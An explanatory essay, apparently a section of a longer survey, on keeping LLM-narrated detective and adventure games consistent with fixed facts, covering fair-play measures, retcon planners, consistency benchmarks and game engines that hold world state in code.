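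Readers of detective fiction have a name for what the detective is owed. In a mystery with fair play, the solution is hard to see coming, but the clues give the reader a real chance of finding it. Wagner, Keydar and Abend (2025), in *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative*, measure this by comparing two readers who name a suspect after each paragraph. A gullible reader falls for surface clues, and a capable one makes much better use of the evidence. The score is the difference between them:

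fair play = share of paragraphs where the capable reader is right − share where the gullible reader is right

A story has a deus ex machina, an ending that nothing earlier in the story points to, if even the best possible reader does no better than guessing before the reveal. With humans as the capable readers and a language model as the gullible reader, Agatha Christie's Hercule Poirot stories scored 0.325 and Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories scored 0.067. Three of the six Holmes stories counted as deus ex machina, and none of the five Poirot stories did.

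Settling on a culprit doesn't guarantee fair clues. Wagner and colleagues scored only stories with one clear culprit and at least one plausible false suspect. Even so, four of ten stories by GPT-4o and six of ten by Llama 3.3 70B gave the capable reader too little advantage. Those models are old, but newer and larger ones in the same test, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, were not consistently better.

The study also warns of "faux fair play", in which readers believe in hindsight that they could have solved a mystery, even though its clues never supported the answer. A system that uses retcon planning could easily produce this, because it writes the ending last and chooses one that turns earlier events into foreshadowing. Players might sincerely call such a mystery fair, so asking them wouldn't show whether it was.

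### Game masters, actors and planning programs

Human game masters changed hidden facts long before language models did. Gwern calls this a standard trick of good Dungeons & Dragons game masters and gives an example from a session in personal experience. The trick is nicknamed the "quantum ogre". The players choose between two roads, and the ogre is waiting on whichever one they take. Swartjes and Vromen (2007) point out in *Emergent Story Generation* that improvising actors also manage without a plot.

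Swartjes, Kruizinga and colleagues built the actors' technique into a program in *Emergent Narrative and Late Commitment* (2008). Its characters can step out of the story and add a fact as though it had been true from the start, in the spirit of "let's pretend my character hated your character, OK?" In their pirate stories, a captain who needs to identify an approaching ship can decide that there are binoculars in his cabin, then go and get them.

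That program drew on a method from *Open-World Planning for Story Generation* (Riedl and Young, 2005). A story planner is a program that searches for a series of actions leading from a starting situation to an ending the author wants. It ordinarily has to accept the starting situation as given, but Riedl and Young let the planner decide parts of it during the search. *Rethinking Traditional Planning Assumptions to Facilitate Narrative Generation* (Ware and Young, 2010) explains that the method sorts facts into true, false and undetermined, and makes an undetermined fact true or false when that helps the story. Rules about which facts exclude each other prevent contradictions. If "Iris is guilty" becomes true, "Tom is guilty" and "Ruth is guilty" must become false. The story's author had to write all these rules by hand, which Ware and Young thought onerous, so they proposed deriving them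 from a general template of the world.

Such planners fill in undecided facts, whereas *Finding Schrödinger's Gun* (Robertson and Young, 2014) describes a planner that rewrites events that have already happened. In its example, taken from *The Dark Knight*, the Joker has kidnapped Rachel and Harvey and taken them to different addresses. The player, as Batman, knows both addresses but not who is at which, and has time to save only one person. The author wants Rachel to die. If the player drives to Rachel's address, an ordinary planner cannot reach the author's ending.

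The modified planner works out what Batman has observed, using the rule that characters see everything at their own location. It deletes the two kidnappings, which he didn't see, and plans them again with the victims swapped. Batman arrives, finds Harvey, and Rachel dies. Computing the whole tree of possibilities took 5.54 seconds. The program checks only for consistency with what the player has observed, so if it had an action for borrowing a coat, it could also switch the guilt from Iris to Tom after the tailor's label.

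*A Model of Superposed States* (Robertson and Young, 2016) describes a system that tracks every world that fits what the player has seen and switches between them to stop the player from breaking the author's plan. This makes a story easier to control, but a player's lucky guess may have no effect.

*Retcon* (Horswill, 2022) gives players more control by letting them gradually settle matters such as tone, genre and relationships. Writers tag story fragments with the assumptions they need, and the program drops any fragment that contradicts what is already established. Despite the name, it narrows the possibilities without changing what is already established.

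The most discouraging result for Gwern comes from *On the Use of Reincorporation in Interactive Drama* (Tomaszewski, 2011). Tomaszewski's program, Marlinspike, chose each new scene to build on as much of the earlier story as possible, so that the player's actions would turn out to matter. This worked in that the stories were more unified and used more of what players had done, but players didn't report better stories or more influence over them. Marlinspike could only choose among scenes that a writer had prepared, so a language model that writes scenes to order might do better. Still, the main benefit expected from retcon planning is that earlier events turn out to matter, and players in this test didn't seem to value that.

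Gwern knew of no attempt to use the method with language models, and nobody appears to have published one as of December 2026. Recent research has mostly kept the truth fixed instead. Rahmati and Zhao (2026), in *Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games*, built an interrogation game around a truth that its author fixed in advance. Their controls cut critical hallucinations by about 65% and stopped the suspect from revealing anything too early. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026), a benchmark for interactive stories, likewise fixes the rules of the plot and lets only the list of current facts change. These results concern how to make a model keep to a fixed truth and don't show whether players would enjoy a movable one more.

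### Which games need a fixed truth

Whatever the player has to work out should be fixed before play begins. In a whodunit, that means the culprit and the events that produce the clues. The mystery can still vary without retcons if, as Bicking suggests, code picks the victim and the murderer at random before play and the model writes a backstory around them. In detective stories that reveal the culprit early, the puzzle is how the crime was done, so the method must be fixed, as must the word in Hangman.

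Puzzle games need fixed locks and keys so that players can learn from failed attempts. The text adventure of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* broke this rule in a famous puzzle that Robertson and Young describe. The player can collect ten tools and will need one of them at the end. If any are missing, the game always requires one that the player left behind. A player who works this out can still win by bringing all ten, but reasoning about the tools won't help.

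Adventures, romances and comedies can leave much more open, because their players mostly want the next scene to be good and to follow from what they did. *Galatea* has no single truth about its statue. Even a murder story doesn't need a fixed culprit if nobody has to work out who it is. In the musical *Drood*, based on Dickens's unfinished novel, the audience votes on the murderer, and the performance is the same every night until the final scene. The film *Clue* has three endings with different murderers.

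Most games will need to fix some facts before play begins and leave others open. The Hale mystery should settle on Iris, her coat and everyone's whereabouts before the detective arrives, but it could leave Ruth's childhood undecided until he asks about it, as long as no clue to the murder depends on the answer.

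## How often do models contradict facts they have been given?

Fixing Iris as the murderer before play begins helps only if the model stays consistent with that fact. In the most direct test so far, the best of six models made a clear mistake within 20 turns in 58 of 100 story worlds, such as contradicting an established fact, breaking a plot rule or ignoring what the player had done. This happened even though the game put an up-to-date list of facts in the model's context on every turn.

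### Earlier tests

The first tests were much simpler. Kim and Schuster (*Entity Tracking in Language Models*, 2023) described seven boxes and their contents, then up to 12 changes, such as moving a book from one box to another, and asked what a given box contained. GPT-3 mostly repeated the original contents. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on code as well as text, did much better, but became less accurate as the number of changes to a box grew. The artificial setting seems to have made the task harder. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) used more natural stories and found that even small models could follow them, and that language models could outperform people.

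A narrator also has to work out what each action does. In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the complete state of a simple text game, the rules and the player's action, and asked for the next state. When something should have changed, GPT-4 was right at most 59.9% of the time. It correctly predicted up to 77.1% of direct effects, such as a tap turning on, but at most 49.7% of the changes that followed on their own, such as the cup under the tap filling. Four of the researchers tried a sample from five games on which GPT-4 did especially poorly. They averaged 80% accuracy, compared with about 50% for GPT-4.

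Errors like these add up over many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it gets *n* steps in a row right with probability *pⁿ*. At 59.9% accuracy per step, the chance of ten correct steps in a row is under 1%. This is an extrapolation, because Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the correct state before each prediction. Measuring accuracy over a long game would require running the model through one.

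### How NCP-Bench works

Ma, Yan and colleagues did this with NCP-Bench, the benchmark described in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* NCP stands for "narrative commitment preservation". The benchmark has 100 story worlds made from film synopses, and in each one the player takes the part of a character, such as Tony Stark in *Iron Man*. A world starts with a fact ledger, an explicit list of current facts that the software stores outside the conversation and updates each turn. The average world has 17 starting facts, an outline of 15 plot steps, and 12 commitments, which are rules that the story has to keep. There are three kinds of commitment, and in the Hale mystery they might look like this:

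- Invariant: something stays true for part of the story. Ruth goes on believing that the coat is Tom's until she sees the tailor's label.
- Ordering: one event comes before another. The detective finds the gap in the wine rack before Tom admits to the theft.
- Achievement: something has to happen for the game to succeed. The detective obtains proof against Iris.

In each turn, a language model first acts as a difficult player. It sees only the visible story, and its prompt encourages moves such as accusing somebody too early or trying to enter a place it shouldn't reach yet. The narrator under test then replies in up to 150 words. It can read the ledger, the commitments, the current plot step and its own earlier replies, and it is instructed not to silently accept facts the player has made up.

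A third model, the auditor, checks whether the reply contradicts the ledger, breaks a commitment, or fails to respond to what the player did. The narrator may block the player's action but must acknowledge it and explain what happened. If the auditor finds any of these conflicts, it checks again, and a confirmed conflict ends the run. Otherwise, the auditor adds any new facts to the ledger and removes outdated ones, and play continues until the story has met all its achievements or reached 100 turns.

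NCP-Bench's starting ledger contains only what the player's character could know, so it omits secrets such as a murderer's identity. The benchmark mainly tests whether narrators respect facts that aren't hidden, though its ordering rules also catch some leaks of hidden ones.

The mistakes are often blatant. In the *Alien* world, the ledger placed Captain Dallas on the bridge, but the narrator put him in a doorway with the words "He's not on the bridge. He's here, waiting." In *Toy Story*, a narrator leaked Buzz Lightyear's name by reporting that there was no sign of him before Woody had ever heard of him. In *From Russia with Love*, the player sent a message, but the narrator described him deleting it unsent. Some of the leaks may come from the choice of films, because a model trained on text about *Toy Story* has learned to associate Buzz with the story, whereas it has no such associations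 for a new mystery.

### How long the narrators last

The table shows results from one run per world. The last three columns give the share of runs that ended with each kind of conflict, and some runs ended with more than one kind.

| Narrator | Average turns | Plot completed | Contradicted a fact | Broke a commitment | Ignored the player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 9.9% | 40% | 24% | 31% |
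| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8 | 10.6% | 64% | 32% | 11% |
| Qwen3 235B | 16.8 | 13.2% | 68% | 33% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 15.4% | 55% | 32% | 23% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7.9 | 12.1% | 65% | 47% | 12% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.9 | 10.3% | 66% | 54% | 11% |

Only 3.5% of the 600 runs reached turn 100 without a conflict. GPT-5.2 lasted longest, but it hardly advanced the story. Kimi K2.5 got as far through the plot in three turns as GPT-5.2 did in 33. A slow narrator has fewer chances to contradict anything, so the number of turns it survives overstates its consistency. In the *Iron Man* world, GPT-5.2 lasted 73 turns and completed one of the 13 plot steps. One of the researchers also narrated that world against the difficult player, and completed all 13 steps in 19 turns without a conflict. This shows that the task is possible, although the result comes from one person who knew the benchmark well, in one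 world.

The prompt may partly explain why GPT-5.2 ignores the player so often. It makes advancing the current plot step the narrator's highest priority, above carrying out what the player attempts, but the auditor penalizes replies that neglect the player.

GPT-5.2 survived 20 turns in 42% of worlds, and from this we can estimate how reliable it is on a single turn. If the chance of a good reply is the same every time, then

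*p*²⁰ = 0.42, so *p* ≈ 0.958

and about one reply in 24 goes wrong. At that rate, half of all games would fail by turn 16, 11% would survive 50 turns, and 1.3% would survive 100. For nine games in ten to reach turn 100, the narrator would need to be right 99.9% of the time, or to make one mistake in about 950 replies.

The assumption of a constant rate doesn't quite hold. At a constant rate, GPT-5.2's runs would have lasted 23 turns on average, but they lasted 33. The runs that got past turn 20 must have lasted at least another 31 turns on average, rather than the expected 23. The risk per turn therefore fell as the games went on. Perhaps runs in the harder worlds ended early and left the easier ones, or perhaps the surviving stories had stalled.

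The risk may also rise as a real game goes on. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They edited the models' earlier answers to contain more or fewer mistakes. The more mistakes a model saw in its own history, the more new ones it made, and larger models were just as affected. Models that reasoned before answering were not affected. NCP-Bench can't detect this effect because it stops at the first conflict. But if Tom wrongly says that Mr Hale's body was in the library, the game usually continues with his mistake in the context, and a model that doesn't reason first may be more likely to make another.

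### Cooperative players and better memory

Ma, Yan and colleagues ran two further comparisons on GPT-4o-mini, both with GPT-5.4-mini as the auditor. One replaced the difficult player with a cooperative one who followed the story. The other gave the narrator HiAgent, a memory system that summarizes earlier parts of the interaction. The figures in brackets are conflicts per 100 turns, calculated from the published averages.

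| | Difficult player | Cooperative player | Difficult player, HiAgent memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average turns | 22.2 | 46.1 | 30.1 |
| Contradicted a fact | 60% (2.7) | 56% (1.2) | 59% (2.0) |
| Broke a commitment | 26% (1.2) | 9% (0.2) | 4% (0.1) |
| Ignored the player | 13% (0.6) | 18% (0.4) | 38% (1.3) |
| Reached turn 100 | 3% | 19% | 3% |

The narrator contradicted a fact less than half as often per turn when players were cooperative. These runs lasted twice as long, but 56% of them still ended in a fact conflict, compared with 60% of the others. The narrator also ignored cooperative players less often per turn, although more of their runs ended that way.

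HiAgent nearly eliminated broken commitments, which suggests that GPT-4o-mini had been losing track of the plot's rules. However, the model also ignored the player twice as often per turn. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* suggests that the summaries dropped the details of what the player had done, which is plausible but untested. Notes can also be wrong or out of date. In Entropic Thoughts' *Getting an LLM to Play Text Adventures*, a model played a text adventure using its own notes. When its notes listed an essential item that the game reported it wasn't carrying, the model relied on the notes and kept trying the same two actions.

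### Why the facts in the context are not enough

Ma, Yan and colleagues propose three causes for these failures, and none of their experiments isolates any of them.

Their first explanation is that models keep no explicit record of the world and have to reconstruct it from the conversation on every turn. That can't fully explain the contradictions, because the narrators in NCP-Bench could read the ledger. A fact in the context still has to influence the reply. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found that models gather the relevant facts when a question calls for them, rather than updating a picture of the world as they read. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) adds, in its summary of such research, that models represent the removal of an object with a fragile signal that suppresses the earlier fact. In the boxes test, the question names the box,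 but when a narrator writes that somebody is standing in a doorway, no question prompts it to retrieve Dallas's location, so it may miss the fact that he is on the bridge.

The second explanation is that models are trained to predict the next token, which doesn't specifically penalize a contradiction that reads well. NCP-Bench can't test this because it includes no model trained differently. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that models simulate an environment considerably better after training on that task, which fits the explanation.

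The third is that models defer to the player. If the detective announces that he took the cellar key yesterday, a model trained to be helpful may accept that he has it. The comparison between difficult and cooperative players is relevant, but it doesn't isolate the effect of false claims, because difficult players also rush ahead, attack people and try absurd things, any of which could cause a contradiction.

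Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this much more cleanly in *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*. In *Call of Cthulhu*, a tabletop horror game, players have to roll dice for risky actions. The researchers had three language models write each action in four versions, then asked 22 models whether each version needed a roll. For example, a player who wants to climb a wall might just try, claim to be an expert, argue that the rough bricks make it easy, or say they have already climbed it. The rules require a roll in all four cases.

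On average, the models waived 9.3% of the required rolls. GPT-5.4 made the wrong decision 8% of the time when the player stated the action plainly, 19% when the player claimed expertise, and 43% when the player offered an irrelevant reason that sounded logical. It never demanded an unnecessary roll, so all its mistakes favored the player. Some of these decisions may be defensible, since rough bricks, for example, are easier to climb, but experienced game masters had reviewed the cases and agreed that they needed a roll.

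Newer models are not reliably better at resisting this pressure. GPT-5.4 was wrong 18% of the time overall, compared with 14% for the older GPT-5, 7% for GPT-5.5 and 3% for Claude Sonnet 5. These rates are for single decisions, and a player who keeps arguing gets many chances to make the model give a wrong answer.

When the players are human, how much it matters that models give way to false claims depends on what researchers count. Rahmati and Zhao had 33 people interrogate a suspect played by Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024. Without the controls they were testing, 17.8% of the suspect's replies contained a serious hallucination. Most were alibis and false leads that the model invented by itself, and it went along with something the player had made up in only 1.3% of them. But this count excludes confessions, which ten players obtained, some by bluffing. One player claimed that the police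 could track a GPS device, and the suspect panicked and confessed. A real suspect might fall for that too, so the confession is a contradiction only if the game's author has established that no such device exists.

### Can we trust the auditor?

All the NCP-Bench figures depend on a language model's judgment of what counts as a conflict. The main auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also played the difficult player. Human experts reviewed its final verdicts on GPT-4o-mini's 100 runs and disputed four, so at most a few percent of those runs ended on a false alarm. All four were borderline fact conflicts where something might have legitimately changed. The review is weaker evidence on whether the auditor missed contradictions earlier in a run, and it didn't cover GPT-5.2, whose 42% is the main result.

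Ma, Yan and colleagues also repeated the GPT-4o-mini test with two other auditors.

| Auditor | Contradicted a fact | Broke a commitment | Ignored the player | Runs without conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60% | 26% | 13% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 32% | 11% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67% | 41% | 15% | 0% |

The auditors all found fact conflicts to be the most common failure, but their counts of broken commitments differed, with GPT-5.2 finding over 50% more than GPT-5.4-mini. Auditors with similar totals may still flag different replies. The auditor also maintains the ledger and decides when a run ends, so changing the auditor changes the game. Large differences between narrators, such as GPT-5.2's 33 turns against Kimi's three, should remain with a different auditor, but differences of a few percentage points might not.

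### Models of late 2026

Much stronger models have since replaced all six narrators, and nobody appears to have published NCP-Bench results for the new ones. The closest evidence comes from tests of narrower skills. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, in which a model must work out the final values of some variables after a long list of changes. Each of its four difficulty levels has an equivalent in a game.

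| Type of change | In a program | In the Hale mystery | Current models on long lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set once | x is 4 | Mr Hale died at nine | Strong |
| Replaced with a new value | x is now 2 | Somebody unlocks the greenhouse | Strong |
| Changed relative to the old value | Add 5 to x | Tom takes two more bottles | Fall to chance |
| Swapped with another variable | Exchange x and y | Ruth and Iris exchange coats | Fall to chance |

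The researchers tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. All four did well on the first two levels but fell to chance on the other two once the list reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. To know who has which coat after many exchanges, a model has to follow every exchange in order, whereas a lock's state depends only on the last thing that happened to it. A hundred turns of NCP-Bench can run to more than 20,000 tokens, but most of that is description, and it contains far fewer changes than a StateBench list of the same length. Most facts in a mystery are also of the two easier kinds. Current models should therefore be able to keep track of the greenhouse door, though StateBench does not test whether they can do so when a player insists that it was open all along.

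*World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models that have to run the world themselves. They receive a story in installments and use software tools to make each event happen in a simulated world. For example, a courier might bring a card to a gate, and a guard might use it to open the gate. Three recent models, GLM 5.3 Flash, Qwen-3.8 Flash and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, completed about three-quarters of what the story required, but they satisfied only 57 to 63% of the requirements about causes, order and timing. All eight models in the study were weakest on causes. The gate might end up open, as the story requires, without the courier handing over the card. In a mystery where the detective has to work out who carried Iris's coat to the greenhouse, the same kind of error would put the coat there without anyone having carried it.

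## How can the game engine hold the facts while the model speaks?

In NCP-Bench, the narrator wrote its prose first, and the auditor then updated the fact ledger to match. Several recent designs reverse that order and, like the older parser games, let only code change the world state. The language model does the jobs that parsers did badly. It works out what the player is trying to do, proposes how the world should change, and writes the description. Code can refuse any proposal that breaks the rules.

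### One turn in Intra

Bicking's text adventure Intra is a fairly simple example of this. Suppose the detective types "I take the greenhouse key from Iris". Intra has no inventory, so assume the author has added a record of who holds the key.

A first call to the model rewrites the input as "Player attempts to take the greenhouse key from Iris". The detective's sentence reports a success, which is the kind of narrative demand Bicking wants to avoid, whereas "attempts" leaves the outcome open. The same step stops players from controlling other characters. If a player types that two characters get into a disagreement, Intra rewrites this as an attempt to provoke one. But the rewritten sentence about the key still implies that Iris has it. If the key is hanging in the kitchen, the game can catch the mistake only by checking its records.

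A player can always speak or walk into an open room, so these actions need no further decision. For anything less clear, a second call gives the model the situation, the attempted action, a roll of a twenty-sided die, and seven questions to answer in order.

| Question | A possible answer for the key |
|---|---|
| Is the action possible, and is the player the one doing it? | Yes, the key is on Iris's belt |
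| Is it trivially easy? | No, she is standing next to him |
| What happens if it succeeds? | He has the key and she hasn't noticed |
| What happens if it fails? | She catches his wrist |
| What makes it easy or difficult, and how difficult is it? | She is nervous and watching him, so it is hard |
| Does the roll decide the outcome or does the plot, and does the action succeed? | The roll is 18, so it succeeds |
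| Do the instructions call for a tag? | Yes, the one that changes who holds the key |

The order matters because the model's earlier answers influence its later ones. The model describes what failure would look like before announcing the result, which makes it harder to turn a failure into a half-success that pleases the player. However, the roll is in the prompt, so it can affect the difficulty rating, and the instructions also let the model ignore the roll. A stricter game would have the model rate the difficulty first and then roll the die in code, though this adds a step.

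The tag is the only part of the model's reply that changes the game's records. In Intra's first puzzle, the player has to open a door from the foyer. The author's instructions for that room tell the model to let any reasonable attempt succeed and to add a "removeRestriction" tag with the name of the room beyond. The code unlocks the door when it finds the tag. If the model writes that the door swings open but omits the tag, the door stays locked. The game shows the rest of the reply to the player as narration and adds it to the event history. Each character later receives only the events it could have witnessed.

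Intra usually has no tag to add. Bicking calls these resolutions ungrounded, because the model describes what happened but no formal state changes. In the version he released, the detective's theft of the key would be ungrounded. It would appear in the history but not in any record, so a later reply could easily put the key back on Iris's belt. He also found that the model invents objects too readily, which makes any particular object less valuable.

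### Game masters that call functions

Function calling is a more formal version of Intra's tags. The developer gives the model a list of functions, such as one that adds an item to an inventory. To use a function, the model writes the function's name and inputs, the program runs it, and the model reads the result before continuing. Bicking avoided function calling because he wanted the game to run on cheap models, which were bad at it in 2025.

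In *You Have Thirteen Hours in Which to Solve the Labyrinth*, Song, Zhu and Callison-Burch (2024) built a game master of this kind for a tabletop game based on the film *Labyrinth*. In one exchange, a player tries to drink a Super Speed potion. The model calls the function for using an item, but the call fails because the code finds only a Super Strength potion. Without the function, the model might well have given the player super speed.

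GPT-4 played 24 scenes as both the players and the game master, and seven people rated the transcripts. With functions for both dice and state, the game master averaged 4.4 for consistency. It averaged 3.5 when it could read the starting state but had no functions, and 3.4 with functions for state alone. Many of the games without a dice function stalled because the players and game master were waiting for a roll that nobody made. The game master with only state functions also kept adding new facts before it had settled the previous challenge.

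The version that people rated most consistent still often recorded the wrong state. Song and colleagues wrote 30 tests, each with a starting state, a piece of dialogue and the state that should result. The top-rated version got 42% of them right. A version with only state functions got 46%, and one in which GPT-4 rewrote the state itself instead of calling functions got 27%. The raters may not have noticed the errors because they were reading prose, and a wrong inventory entry does no visible harm until somebody needs the item. Newer models should do better than GPT-4, but a game designer can't assume that the recorded state is correct just because the story reads consistently.

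### Orchestrated Reality

*Orchestrated Reality* (Huang, Li and Fang, 2026) puts more checks between the model and the records. It stores the world as a tree of JSON files, which are text files with named fields that a program can read. One file holds a town's entrances and weapons laws, and another the player's name and background. A turn goes through four stages, called Plan, Diff, Validate and Apply. In the paper's example turn, the player walks from a town square into a tavern.

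1. Plan: the software gathers the few records that matter for this turn, including the player's location, a barkeep and a guard, and puts them in the model's context.
2. Diff: the model returns a paragraph about the smell of ale and woodsmoke, along with a proposed change that sets the player's position to the tavern.
3. Validate: the software checks that the change has the right format, that whoever proposes it may edit that field, and that the game's rules allow it. Anyone can enter a public tavern, so it passes.
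4. Apply: the software saves the change, adds it to a log, and computes a fingerprint of the new state.

An author can use the log to trace a wrong fact to the turn that introduced it, much as a programmer can trace the two Ms. Dunbars in *Deadline* to the bug that produced them.

The paper describes such a game as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of someone who acts without seeing everything. It has six parts:

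(S, A, Ω, O, F, ρ₀)

S is the set of possible world states, and ρ₀ gives the probabilities of the starting ones. A is the set of actions, each made up of a kind and its details, such as "move" and "to the tavern". Ω is everything the player might read or see on screen, and O produces it from the state. F is the four-stage pipeline, which produces the next state from the current state and the action. If δ stands for one proposed change, the state after turn *t* is

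*s*ₜ₊₁ = Apply( *s*ₜ, all δ that pass the format, permission and rule checks )

The player receives only what O produces, so O determines how much of the hidden state the game reveals. The next state depends on the current state and the action, not on the conversation. If the game has recorded that Iris has the key, it doesn't matter that the model can no longer read the scene from three hours ago in which she picked it up.

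Taken literally, the formula can duplicate the key when the detective steals it, because it tests each change separately and keeps the ones that pass. Suppose the theft removes the key from Iris's possessions and adds it to the detective's. If he has permission to edit his own record but not hers, only the second change goes through and there are now two keys. An author can prevent this by giving the key a single field for its holder.

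The implementation also differs from the formal model in that one call to the language model writes both the prose and the proposed changes, so the prose describes an outcome that the software has not yet approved. Huang, Li and Fang acknowledge that nothing validates the prose itself.

The researchers' evidence is 15 incidents that they chose from the engine's own play history as illustrations. Nine illustrate how the system passes work to specialist and character models. Five show stored records bringing back something from earlier play, such as a named entity that reappeared 16 turns after its introduction. Only one illustrates the validated changes that are the paper's main idea. Because the incidents were hand-picked, they show that the system runs but not how often it fails. About five people tested it informally over three months. A small trial against simpler versions was too noisy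 to yield a result. The researchers plan to compare the system with ordinary chat role-play by having each player try both, but they have not yet run that study.

### World-state transformations

Another way to make the model's proposals safer is to allow very few kinds. In Góngora, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2026), *World-State Transformations for Neuro-symbolic Interactive Storytelling*, the model can suggest only moving an item, opening a blocked passage, or moving the player. A symbolic engine, meaning ordinary code that works on explicit records, checks each suggestion and carries it out.

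Here the author programs outcomes instead of the actions a parser game requires. The detective might pick Iris's pocket, ask her politely or offer to fetch her something from the greenhouse. The author doesn't have to write code for any of these, because they all end with the key moving into the detective's inventory, and the model only has to recognize that outcome.

Eight people each played two short scenarios, half of them in English and half in Spanish, with either Llama 3 70B or Gemini 1.5 Flash as the model. In one scenario, a girl has to get through a locked door to find her turtle and bring it to the kitchen. In the other, a gaucho with magical powers has to put out a wall of fire and solve a riddle to reach a prisoner. All eight players finished both. One ignored the locked door and climbed into the garden through a window that existed only in a description.

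The researchers went through every turn and counted the errors.

| What went wrong | Turtle scenario | Prisoner scenario | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model handled an item wrongly | 15 | 1 | It called the turtle by her nickname, Hojita, which the code didn't recognize |
| The model handled a passage wrongly | 1 | 6 | It accepted a wrong answer to the riddle |
| The model handled the player's movement wrongly | 2 | 5 | It misread "As I walk through the door I look around" |
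| The code made changes in the wrong order | 7 | 0 | The player walked to the kitchen and put the turtle down, but the code tried to put her down first |
| The records lacked a detail | 1 | 0 | A player took "the other hammer" and the model couldn't tell which one that was |

In the Hojita case, the model interpreted the player correctly, but the code matched the name too literally. Intra avoids some of these errors by searching for the closest valid name and writing the corrected version into the history, so that the model later copies the right one. The riddle failure is worse because the model accepted wrong answers from two players even though the correct answer was in its context. The engine didn't block the result because opening that door was a legal action. For a riddle with a one-word answer, the code could compare the player's word with the correct one.

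The study doesn't report how many turns people played, so we can't calculate an error rate from the counts. Góngora and colleagues suggest that transformations encourage creative play, but nobody played a version without them for comparison.

### What the checks miss

A validator can confirm that a change is legal, but not that it matches what the player just read. Suppose the model writes that Iris hands the detective the key to the greenhouse, but the proposed change gives him the key to the cellar. The cellar key exists, Iris has it, and she is allowed to give it away, so every check passes. The game now records that the detective has the cellar key, so when he tries the greenhouse door, it responds that he doesn't have the key to it. The player will probably conclude that Iris tricked him.

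Some facts don't fit any field in the game's records. In a 24-turn session of *Orchestrated Reality*, a character's missing finger moved from one hand to the other because no field recorded which hand it was. The details that Iris invents about her office, such as the low lamp or the dry ink, would have the same problem. A game can't have a field for every such detail, but it can also store loose notes. *CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated game master for a simplified version of *Dungeons & Dragons* that attaches notes to squares of its map. If a player smashes a table, the game saves a sentence about it with that square and sends the sentence to the model again when somebody comes near. Code can't enforce such a note, but the note will at least be in the model's input.

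A model can write incorrect prose even when the record is correct. The narrators in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* contradicted their own ledgers, and six of the nine experienced players who tested *CriticaLLM* said that the narration didn't match the map. For the few facts that decide a mystery, an author can still do what Infocom did and have the program print a fixed sentence, such as "The greenhouse door is locked". The model can then write everything around it.

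### What checks cost in time and money

*LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) reviews 42 papers on game characters and similar agents, published between 2023 and early 2026. Of these, 69% give the model some description of the world state, but only 17% use tool or function calls. Two papers (5%) include a safety filter that runs during play. Most of this research therefore gives the model the facts without a mechanism to make it stick to them, though the count of function calls leaves out systems like Intra that use tags.

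Delay is one reason to keep the system simple. Three-quarters of the papers treat response time as a concern, but only seven report any figures. For large models running in the cloud, replies took between about 2.6 and 15 seconds. In the study with the 15-second delay, 40% of participants complained about it. Those systems used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the figures are dated, but delays from separate calls still add up with faster models. If a call takes 2.6 seconds, a game that interprets the input, decides the outcome and writes the prose in three separate calls needs almost eight. Checking in code that Iris has the key adds almost no delay, while using another model to check the prose against the record adds a whole call, plus a rewrite if the check fails.

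Munk, Valdivia and Burelli (2026), in *High-quality generation of dynamic game content via small language models*, measured what rewrites cost. Their model has only a billion parameters and runs on a gaming PC, where it writes posters that smear a character's rival in a medieval town. Code alone calculates the effect on each character's reputation, so nothing in the poster can change the score. The game keeps generating posters until one passes a check. If a poster passes with probability *p*, the expected wait is

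loading time + (time per attempt) / *p*

The most compressed version of the model takes 1.145 seconds to load and 0.678 seconds per attempt. With GPT-4o as a fairly lenient judge, half of the prompts needed 2.1 seconds or less, well within the researchers' five-second limit. By the strictest human standard, only 20% of the model's posters were good enough, which would raise the wait to 1.145 + 0.678 / 0.20 = 4.5 seconds. These times exclude the check itself, which ran in the cloud. The researchers have not yet found a way to run it on the player's machine.

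The most common way to reduce delay is to use a smaller model, as 14 of the 42 papers did. None of those 14 measured how much quality this lost, and a smaller model may make more of the mistakes that the checks are meant to catch.

Mian and colleagues name latency as the biggest practical obstacle to commercial use and list five others. Studios can't review every line in advance or guarantee an age rating, because the same question may get a different answer each time. Models work less well in many languages other than English, and several players in one world may try to change the same facts at once. Cost grows with the audience. A million daily players with 50 exchanges each would produce 50 million model calls a day, and a design with three calls per exchange would triple that. A saved game can easily store the facts held in code, but to restore a conversation exactly, it must also store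 the history, the character's memory and the model's random seed.

### What checks cost in freedom

Every check will sometimes refuse a reasonable action. *CriticaLLM* has a second model judge each action before the game master acts on it. All nine testers had actions rejected, and six considered the rejections mostly legitimate. But the judge also rejected a player's attempt to shoot an arrow at a ghost, on the grounds that ghosts aren't physical, and stopped a female character from exploring alone after allowing a male character to do so. Six of the nine testers also said that the checks were easy to get around.

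Six players also felt that their choices had little or no effect. Berlaimont and colleagues attribute this partly to the game master's short memory, since it reads only a summary of the plot and the last three phases of play. They also see a conflict between protecting the planned story and adapting it to what players want, which more memory would not remove.

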